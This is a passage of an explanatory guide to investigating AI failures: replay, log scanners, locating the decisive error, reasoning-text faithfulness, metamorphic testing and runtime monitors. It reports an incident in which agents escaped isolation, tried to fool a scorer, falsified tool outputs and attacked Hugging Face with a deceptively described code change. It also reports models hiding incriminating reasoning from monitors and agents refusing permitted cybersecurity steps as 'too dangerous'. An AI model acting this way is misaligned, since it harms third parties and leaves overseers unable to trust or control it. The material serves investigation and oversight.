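| With the old note | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Without the old note | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Difference | | 75 percentage points | 46 to 87 percentage points |

If the note made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in a million. The size of the effect is less certain because the interval is wide. The calculation assumes the runs are independent, which might not be true if the supplier returns stored answers to repeated requests.

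Twenty runs of each version are much better than one. At these rates, a single run of each would have about a one in four chance of missing the pattern of a 2 with the note and a different score without it.

The result is good evidence that the note makes the tested model much more likely to give this letter a 2. If the model behaved the same way on 3 March, it would have given the letter a 2 in about 90% of runs with the note and 15% without it. At least 75 of those 90 percentage points would then be due to the note, so the chance that the note caused the original score of 2 would be at least roughly 83% (75 ÷ 90), before allowing for sampling error.

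The "if" is important, because the investigators have only the supplier's word that the version is the same.

The test also doesn't show which property of the note mattered, because deleting it made the letter shorter and moved the urgent symptom closer to the beginning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend harmless text of the same length as one comparison, so the investigators could replace the note with an equally long passage about parking and run that version 20 times too. If the score of 2 became rare, the note's content would be the likely reason, but if it stayed common, the letter's length or the symptom's position would be a better explanation.

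A change that works doesn't have to reverse the original mistake, as Canale and Soulis also note. An instruction telling the model to check the dates of old notes might improve the score just as much as deleting the note. The doctor who copied the note, the supplier whose model gave it too much weight and the director who let low scores go unchecked could all have prevented the delay, and the 40 runs don't show how to divide the blame among them. The runs also concern a single letter, so they can't show how many other patients have had urgent symptoms hidden by an old note.

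### When replay fails

If the supplier has retired the model, playback still works but re-execution is impossible. Tests on its replacement would show only how the replacement behaves. Luan and colleagues caution that the model name they requested did not identify a verified, fixed version. In other cases the model still exists but its owner won't let investigators use it. The hospital should therefore rerun a letter as soon as anyone questions its score, and could ask the supplier for a contract that keeps old versions available for as long as the hospital keeps its records.

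Tools and databases also change. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered a request normally in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay. The agents failed both times, but for different reasons, so the researchers did not count this as reproducing the failure. A changed database can also make a model look better than it was. If the hospital's model could look up patient histories, a rerun in May would find the emergency admission of 9 April and might rate the letter urgent because of it. The investigators would need a copy of the database as it stood on 3 March.

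An input that nobody recorded can be harder to notice. Suppose the supplier adds the current date to each request without telling the hospital. On 3 March, a letter about bleeding "since 10 February" describes a three-week-old problem. In late May, the same letter describes a problem more than three months old, and the model might score it differently. The hospital's request would be identical both times, so strict playback of its own software would reveal nothing wrong.

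Re-executing an agent could book a second appointment, pay an invoice again or delete more files. Playback avoids this by returning the stored confirmation instead of repeating the action. But as Luan and colleagues point out, a stored confirmation doesn't recreate what the action produced. If the replay switches to live execution after the booking step and the agent looks for the appointment, it will find nothing and may report an error that never occurred in March.

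Shah's tests avoid the problem by using simulated tools, and Chawla and Koul recommend a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system, for destructive ones. The hospital's sandbox would need the booking data as it stood just before 09:14:10 on 3 March, with outgoing letters and text messages switched off. The test programs should also run under an account without permission to change the live system, in case someone connects them to it by mistake.

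## Reading the record and finding the cause

The hospital's replay of letter R-7706 tested one suspected cause, the old note. Investigators also need a way to identify possible causes to test and to look for the same fault in thousands of other records that nobody has time to read.

### A timeline and a list of rival causes

Investigators put the events in order, list every cause that could have produced them, and work out what the record should contain if each cause were the real one. They then check the record and rule out any cause it contradicts. Some causes would leave no trace, and those should stay on the list as untested.

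The first step is to check the timeline, because this rules out some causes with little effort. If someone on staff edited the triage instructions at 11:00 on 3 March, for example, the edit can't have affected a letter the model scored at 09:14 that day.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, which are useful prompts for listing possible causes. System factors include training data, standing instructions, learning methods and scaffolding. Contextual factors cover the task, the tools and the available information. The cognitive error occurs just before the harm, and the system and context help cause it. An explanation that starts with "the model misjudged the letter" therefore also needs to cover what contributed to the misjudgment.

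For R-7706, the list might look like this:

| Possible cause | Group | What the record should show if it is true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning software dropped a page | Contextual: information | Text sent is shorter than the image | Ruled out |
| Instructions contain a mistake | System: standing instructions | A fault in the stored text of version 7 | None found |
| Triage program misread the reply | System: scaffolding | Stored score differs from the reply | Ruled out |
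| Model gave the old note too much weight | Cognitive: understanding | Score changes when the note is removed | Supported by replay |
| Supplier changed the model | System: training | A different version on 3 March | Untested, because only the supplier vouches for the version |

Some causes fit two groups, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing the one that helps most in finding a fix. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the developer can improve the checks on incoming text, and the organisation using the agent can block the page.

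Causes can also combine. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator who tested such changes one at a time might find no fault with any of them.

The list should always include the possibility that nothing malfunctioned. Suppose the supplier trained the model to copy how clerks had sorted old letters, and the clerks usually trusted a family doctor's note that symptoms had settled. The model would then have treated R-7706 as it was trained to. Checking the software would reveal no fault, because the mistake would lie in the supplier's choice of what to copy or in the hospital's decision to let low-scoring letters through unread.

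### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much investigators can learn from a timeline. On the evening of 18 March, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The system was active and an operator was in the driver's seat, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

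The car's log showed that its sensors had detected the pedestrian, Herzberg, in the dark. DeepLearning.AI's *Blind Spot*, a summary of the board's findings, says that the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle and did not register that she was moving. Over the next several seconds, the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her repeatedly. The label switched among car, bicycle and "other", and the software reset its tracking with each change.

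The resets mattered because predicting where something is going takes more than one position. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person covers almost eight metres in 5.6 seconds, which is far enough to show that they are crossing the road. Software that discards the earlier positions treats the person as a series of new objects that have barely moved. Investigators could work this out only because the log held the intermediate labels and their times, not just the final label and the braking command.

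According to ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, the board's preliminary report gave the order of labels as unknown object, vehicle and then bicycle. But in the later reconstruction, the first label was vehicle. It's sensible to treat an early timeline as a draft, particularly when people are already using it to assign blame.

Some of what the car did was by design. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Uber had not designed the car to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash by braking hard, so a search for a brake fault would have found nothing. The software also used closeness to a crosswalk to recognise pedestrians, and Herzberg was not near one.

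Investigators who read only the car's log would have blamed the tracking software and missed other causes, which lay in how people at Uber had decided to test it. Uber's test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff, and it had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the board also learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode. Most were minor, but in one the car hit a post in a bicycle lane.

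### Searching thousands of records

A team can read the log of one crash line by line, but a busy service produces far more than anyone can read. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out a method for large collections. The work comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and partners including its American counterpart and the evaluation group METR. It relies on *scanners*, which are programs or language models that search records for a defined pattern. The steps are:

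1. State the purpose of the analysis and learn how the records came about.
2. Put the records in a database with consistent fields.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into specific signals to look for.
5. Build a scanner for those signals.
6. Validate the scanner against labels from people.
7. Use the results, either to flag cases for action or as data for statistics.

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with agents that attempted each of 40 cybersecurity challenges ten times. The scores were unexpectedly low. They read some transcripts and found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. They first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed agents that refused in other words. They then gave a language model four categories to choose from: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent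 refusal.

Early versions of the scanner sometimes continued the challenge instead of grading the transcript, so the instructions had to mark clearly where the transcript began and ended. Dubois and colleagues also recommend having the scanner explain its reasons before giving a grade and cite the relevant lines, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. An "other" category can catch cases that nobody anticipated.

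The second step needs more care in an accident investigation than in their example. They removed incomplete runs, which is reasonable when measuring how well agents perform, but after an accident the run that broke off halfway may be the most important record.

### Validating the scanner

Investigators validate a scanner by having people label a sample of records without seeing its answers, then comparing the two sets of labels. The sample should include records from every category, borderline cases, and records the scanner did not flag. Without the unflagged records, they can't find what the scanner missed. When the question is a matter of judgement, several people should label each record. If the investigators switch to another model, they have to validate again.

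The refusal scanner chose the correct one of the four categories for 99.0% of 400 samples. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single researcher on the project labelled the samples. After reviewing the results, the team also changed the definition of indirect refusal and checked the new version against the same samples, although fresh ones would have been a fairer test. Refusals are also relatively easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues say nobody yet knows how large a validation sample should be or how quickly scanners get worse as transcripts get longer.

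Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose the hospital builds one to find letters in which an old note hides a new urgent symptom, and runs it on 10,000 transcripts, each consisting of a letter and the model's reply. Suppose 50 of them have the fault, and the scanner finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- true cases flagged: 50 × 0.90 = 45
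- false alarms: 9,950 × 0.01 = 99.5
- share of flags that are right: 45 ÷ 144.5 = about 31%

More than two-thirds of the flags are wrong, which could easily go unnoticed in validation. In a sample of 200 true cases and 200 others, the same scanner would flag 180 of the true cases and two of the others, so 99% of its flags would be right. Investigators therefore need to recalculate this percentage using the share of true cases they expect in the full collection.

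The scanner is still very useful, because a nurse can read 145 letters in a day but not 10,000. But the number of flags would be a bad estimate of the number of patients affected, because it is nearly three times too high.

Running a second scanner on the flagged letters would help if its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's. With the same error rates, it would pass about 40 true cases and one false alarm, but the two scanners together would miss about ten of the 50 letters instead of five. In practice, two language models may well misjudge the same letters.

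Misses are hard to find by sampling. Only five of the roughly 9,855 unflagged letters would have the fault, so a nurse who read 200 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding even one. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a broader scanner in such cases. The hospital could first find every letter that contains an old note, then have people sort those.

### Finding the step that went wrong

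An agent's run may have hundreds of steps, and the error can come long before anyone could notice it. Researchers usually define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents has to count the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieves the correct table at step 12. Another makes the decisive error at step 16 by overlooking the film *Demon Slayer*, and the wrong answer, five instead of six, appears at step 19.

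DeFA uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they went, and chooses one step as decisive. Deng and colleagues tested it on two collections of failed runs. These are the results with the model that gave the highest exact accuracy, compared with simply asking the same model to read the whole run:

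| Collection | Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Read whole run | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| | DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs | Read whole run | 69.7% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| | DeFA | 80.3% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

On the first collection, even the best method picked the wrong step almost half the time. An earlier system, *FALAT* (2026), found the exact step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated teams of agents and 29.1% of runs by hand-designed teams. Near misses are common, however. On the first collection, the simple method came within three steps of the right one nearly as often as DeFA, so DeFA adds little for an investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway.

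The higher scores on the second collection should be treated with caution, because its makers created the failures by injecting an error into each run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that such errors can be located without reading the text of the run. In one group of 311 runs, the agent's reasoning text nearly always stopped at the injected error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning text was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read the runs.

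Models trained on the answers relied on this accident. They scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most nine points. DeFA uses models without such training, so this cue probably explains little of its score.

Natural errors look different from injected ones. On another collection, a simple program that looked only at the words in one step at a time found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of injected errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The two methods tied overall only because of the mix of failures in the collection. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers also report the score from always naming the first, middle or last step, and credit a method only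 with its improvement over the best of these.

The answers themselves are also somewhat uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that human labels for the decisive step are expensive and often ambiguous. Calling a step decisive means claiming that correcting it would have saved the run, and DeFA's model infers this by reading the record. An investigator should treat the named step as the first to test by counterfactual replay.

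### Whether reasoning text reveals the cause

Much of this work would be unnecessary if a model's reasoning text reliably recorded why it gave its answer. Researchers often test this by slipping a hint into a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

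The reasoning text can also look much the same whatever the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared pairs of runs in which a model reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found their reasoning 96% as similar as the reasoning in pairs that agreed. Readable steps also don't necessarily affect the result. In a test in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), adding a hint sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer.

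The absence of a factor from the model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't the cause. Suppose the hospital's investigators could read the reasoning and thought there was a 50% chance that the old note caused the low score. Suppose also that the note's influence would appear in the reasoning 20% of the time if the note was the cause, and never otherwise. If it didn't appear, the probability that the note was the cause would fall only to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%.

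A mention is more useful because investigators can check it against the rest of the record. Researchers distinguish *faithfulness* (whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer) from *monitorability* (whether a reader can use the text to detect a problem). OpenAI accepts that reasoning text is not fully faithful and focuses on monitorability, because it considers complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

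Good evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked models to find security flaws in code. When they suppressed a pattern in one model's activations linked to identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning reflected something that influenced the answer.

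A panel of three AI judges still couldn't assess the reasoning reliably, even with the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. Its grades of correct, partly correct or incorrect matched the human grades in 42% of cases, whereas grading every case "correct" would have matched in 53%. Across three models, the panel recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One of the incorrect analyses described an overflow that could not occur in the way it claimed, and all three judges accepted the explanation. Two people working independently agreed moderately well, so the task was difficult but possible. Investigators who use an AI to read reasoning text should expect it to accept wrong explanations too easily.

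Reasoning text may also be getting less useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The overview still concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the reasoning.

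Li and colleagues warn that when a supplier releases only a summary of the reasoning, the summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Investigators often find their best leads in those hesitations.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and, in unusual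 detail, how those findings could be wrong.

The investigators worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning text. Their first set of about 285 transcripts was a poor sample because OpenAI had picked it by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, some of which were already in the first set. These gave a much better view of the agents on the board, but not of the many agents in the tests that never used it.

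The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and contained a little over 90% of the activity itself. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, but the investigators saw no successful edit of the source logs.

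Their explanation fits Ezell and colleagues' chain of causes fairly well. The first cause was the context. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but then made an error of understanding. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, when OpenAI ran no such check. The attack grew out of their efforts to learn how the scorer worked, and Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined it despite recognising that it was outside their task.

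The account of their motives relies heavily on reasoning text, which can be incomplete or misleading. The account has some independent support because most messages in the day or so before the attack also concerned ways to fool the scorer.

The investigators could say much less about system factors. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. But the agreed scope excluded how training produced the behaviour, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data dated from 7 July onwards.

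OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. Air accident investigators don't have to consider this, because they have a legal right to the evidence.

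#### Relying on an AI to read the evidence

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million each, 1,300 of them would come to nearly a billion words, which would take one person about 22 years to read at eight hours a day. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could, but they found short excerpts hard to understand without the surrounding text and expect that other errors remain.

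A consistent bias is harder to correct than scattered errors. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless description. The AI reader did not clearly say this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested the first might have overstated the seriousness of the behaviour, because other agents had approved the change.

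GPT-5.6 Sol also had something close to a conflict of interest, since it accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed. It would have been useful to give the same transcripts to another company's model, and to have people label a sample without seeing the AI's conclusions. The investigators would still have needed AI readers. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but could not have covered the material in six days.

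#### The missing model

The other 95% or so of the agents used an internal research model that the investigators could not run. OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers had no access either. This was an understandable response to a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out the most informative tests, such as giving the model only solvable tasks, or telling it truthfully how the scorer worked, and seeing whether it still tried to cheat. The claim that impossible tasks drove the behaviour is plausible and fits the transcripts, but nobody could test it experimentally. A sealed test environment, open to investigators but disconnected from everything else, might have kept the model contained while allowing these tests.

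### How confident to be

Dehghantanha and Homayoun link what investigators can conclude to what they can reach:

| Access | What investigators can do | What they can usually report |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Compare versions of the weights, trace behaviour to training data, examine activations | A specific cause, with high confidence |
| Grey-box | Match up logs, check instructions and stored documents, replay the parts they control | A probable cause and a partial reconstruction |
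| Black-box | Send test inputs, analyse outputs, experiment on a substitute model | A pattern of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

These grades are better read as upper limits. Li and colleagues had white-box access to the models they studied, but in another experiment, none of the seven methods they used found a compact mechanism that made a model follow an authority's hint. OpenAI owned the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but owning the weights is of limited use while nobody can run them. Black-box findings have a further weakness, because there is no established way to calculate how far a result from a substitute model applies to the real one.

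It also helps to rate the evidence for each finding separately, because one investigation can support some conclusions much better than others. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence that agents coordinated an attack is very strong because the messages and transcripts agree. The evidence about their motives is weaker, and the investigation provides almost none about why training produced agents that would behave this way.

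With its limited grey-box access, the hospital can say with high confidence how its own software and staff handled R-7706. It can say with medium confidence that the old note caused the low score, because the replay may have used a different version of the model. It can only guess why the model relies on old notes, though the supplier might be able to find out from the training data. The patient's lawyer, with only the letter and the score, could show that the score was wrong but would have little basis for saying why.

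## Checking results when the right answer is unknown

The patient in letter R-7706 became an emergency case five weeks later, so investigators know the letter got the wrong score. For nearly all the other letters from that day, the hospital doesn't know the right score and may never find out. A *test oracle* is a source that says what the correct output is for a given input. The *oracle problem* is that many tasks have no oracle that is practical to use.

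Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. It's easy to check that the roads on the route exist, but hard to check that no other route is shorter. The hospital's nurses could act as an oracle for a sample of letters, which would show how often the model is wrong. But if they read every letter, the model would save no work. The hospital therefore also needs checks that can expose a wrong score when the right one is unknown.

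### Metamorphic testing

Chen and colleagues' solution was to check a program's outputs against each other. On two-way roads, the shortest route from A to B is exactly as long as the shortest route from B to A. If a program gives two different lengths, at least one is wrong, and the tester can see this without knowing the right length. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule of this kind. It states how the output should change, or stay the same, when someone changes the input in a known way. Testing with one takes four steps:

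1. Agree on a relation that any correct system would satisfy.
2. Take real inputs and make the change.
3. Run the component on both versions.
4. Count the pairs that break the relation, and read a sample of them to see how many are real faults.

The hospital's clinicians might agree on these relations:

| Change to the letter | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Say the same thing in different words | Stay the same |
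| Put the second page first | Stay the same |
| Add a clear warning sign, such as coughing up blood | Never fall |
| Add last year's note saying that older symptoms have settled | Stay the same |

The last relation comes from the replay of R-7706, in which an old note appeared to have lowered the score. Past incidents are a good source of relations because they show which changes the model handles badly.

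In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni collected 191 relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models broke the relations in 18% of about 560,000 tests, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The researchers read more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their software, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

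Many false alarms came from comparing free-text answers. For example, "son" and "successor" both correctly describe what Charles II was to Charles I. The hospital avoids this problem because its model returns a single digit. But the most common cause of false alarms was an input change that altered the meaning too much or too little, which could easily happen when someone rewords a referral letter.

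#### Checking that a rewording keeps its meaning

Software that measures how similar two texts are may rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very close. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, instead used models to check whether one text implies another. They kept a rewording of a medical question only if it and the original implied each other. Of 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and a clinician who reviewed those rejected 15.

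They then gave the questions to 16 small open models. On average, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the set of questions. For 15% to 37% of questions, a model was right on one version and wrong on another. Replacing clinical terms with everyday language was among the most disruptive changes.

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) used a similar filter but focused its changes on the words that most influenced the model. This found 2.3 times as many verified failures as less targeted changes. Some of its methods for finding these words require access to the model's internals, but one just masks a word and measures how the prediction changes. The hospital could do a cruder version by deleting phrases and seeing how the score changes.

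People should still read a sample of the rewordings. One of Chen and Besenk's own examples changes "fresh perspective" to "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The model under test is supposed to detect whether a review is positive, so a different answer for the reworded review would hardly be a fault.

#### How much change is normal

A score can also change by chance. Cho and colleagues reran the tests behind 99,099 violations nine more times, and only 28% of the violations occurred in all ten runs. The hospital should therefore send some letters twice without changing them. If 4% of the unchanged letters get a different score the second time, and 11% of reworded letters do, the rewording accounts for only about seven of those 11 percentage points.

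Wording influences people too. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked physicians and five older models whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. They rewrote cases in a more colourful or more anxious tone, and changed or removed the patient's gender, which overlaps with tests for unequal treatment. In cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, the physicians' average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem.

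#### Adding a warning sign

The rule that a warning sign should never lower the score is too weak, because a model that ignores the sign still passes. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on rating urgency from conversations between nurses and patients. The ratings depended mainly on the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint. Deleting later turns barely changed how well the ratings matched the correct ones, even though Claude and GPT both found the warning signs in those turns when asked to list them. All six models did better with complete records, which are closer to the hospital's letters.

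A model that ignored the second page of every letter would still pass this test, because adding a warning sign there would never lower its score. The hospital could also require that a letter with this particular sign added gets at least a 4. Clinicians would then have to commit to a minimum score, but only for signs where they have no doubt. They should also try the sign in several places in the letter.

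#### Why a consistently wrong model passes

A model that gives every letter a 2 satisfies all four relations in the hospital's table, because its score never changes. Real models can be wrong in the same way on a smaller scale. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the original answer was wrong in about 37% of cases, and the outputs violated the relation in only about a quarter of those. In the rest, the model usually made a similar mistake on the changed input.

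R-7706 might well have passed the rewording test, because any faithful rewording would have kept the old note and the model would probably have given the letter a 2 each time. Even when a test finds a violation, it doesn't show where the fault lies. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that a failed test of ordinary software leads to a particular piece of code, while the cause in a language model may be spread over billions of learned numbers.

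### Comparison with a second system

Another way to look for errors is to give the same input to a second system and investigate when the two disagree. This works only when the second system is right where the first is wrong, so it depends on how many errors the two share.

Engineers once hoped that independently written programs would share very few errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of this. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Six programs never failed on those cases, and the others were right more than 99% of the time.

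At least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half the faults affected more than one program. For example, three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, so programmers working independently still make mistakes in the same places.

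#### The effect of shared errors

Suppose the hospital adds a second model, and each model is wrong on 4% of letters, or 80 a day. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, which is about three letters a day. If the models share half their errors, both are wrong on 2%, or 40 letters a day.

Some of those 40 would still show up as disagreements, because the models may give different wrong scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong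 option 87% of the time.

If the hospital's two models gave the same wrong score in 60% of their 40 shared errors, then each day:

- 24 letters would get the same wrong score from both models, and nobody would notice;
- 16 would get two different wrong scores;
- 80 would get one right score and one wrong one.

The models would disagree on 96 letters, which a nurse could read in just over three hours. Reading them would expose 56 of the first model's 80 errors, which is useful but well short of the roughly 77 expected if the models' errors were independent. The hospital can't measure how much the errors really overlap from the disagreements alone, so it needs a set of letters scored by experts.

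#### Choosing the second system and handling disagreement

A less accurate second model can be the better choice. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a mixed group of models averaging 72% accuracy answers a question correctly, while a group averaging 81%, almost all from one family, gets it wrong. Adding more models also has limits. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that knowing how often every pair of models fails together isn't enough to work out how often they all do. All the models failed together on 5.2% of one maths benchmark, but on none of 130 science questions.

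Letting the systems vote has had mixed results. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. On the Colombian law questions, however, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

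Treating disagreement as a reason to stop is often safer. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results. The Airbus A310 also had two programs controlling its slats and flaps. A large enough difference between their results disconnected the system, which was acceptable because the crew could fly and land safely without it. The hospital could likewise respond to a disagreement by sending the letter to a nurse.

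### Plausibility limits and runtime monitors

Some answers can't be right, or are very unlikely to be, whatever the input. A *runtime monitor* is software that checks each output against rules that exclude such answers before anything acts on it. If the output breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it or hands the case to a safer system.

The simplest rules are bounds. An urgency score must be a whole number from 1 to 5, and a drug dose must be below the maximum for the patient's weight. Identities are stricter because they tie several numbers together. The lines of an invoice must add up to its total, and a closing bank balance must equal the opening balance plus receipts minus payments. A closed tank can't hold more water than it started with plus what flowed in.

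Sometimes a monitor can verify the whole answer. Chen and colleagues mention a program that solves a set of equations, where anyone can put the solution back into the equations and see whether they hold. Checking is rarely so much easier than solving. Usually, as they note about program checkers in general, an output may be wrong even if the checker accepts it, though any output it rejects is certainly wrong.

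R-7706's score of 2 was within every limit, and there is no identity that a triage score must satisfy. The hospital's draft policy of sending letters with certain symptoms to a nurse would be a more useful monitor, because it is based on the letter itself. Suppose 300 letters a day mention one of these symptoms, and 180 already go to a nurse because they scored 4 or 5. The policy would add 120 letters a day, or four hours of work. It would still miss symptoms described in unusual words, and it would also send the nurse letters that say "no bleeding".

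A monitor can also watch the totals, although this can't detect a single misjudged letter. If the model normally gives 200 of the day's 2,000 letters a 4 or 5, chance alone would make that number vary by about 13 either way on a typical day. A fall to 150 would be very unlikely by chance, so someone should find out whether the supplier has changed the model. Real days vary more, since Mondays and holidays bring different patients, so the hospital should base its alarm threshold on several months of its own figures.

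#### Trusted fallbacks

Blocking an output helps only if something safe can take over. Control engineers sometimes pair a complex controller with a much simpler one whose behaviour they can fully analyse. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to the simple one when the machine gets close to a safety limit. The simple controller may be slow or inefficient, but it only has to keep the machine safe.

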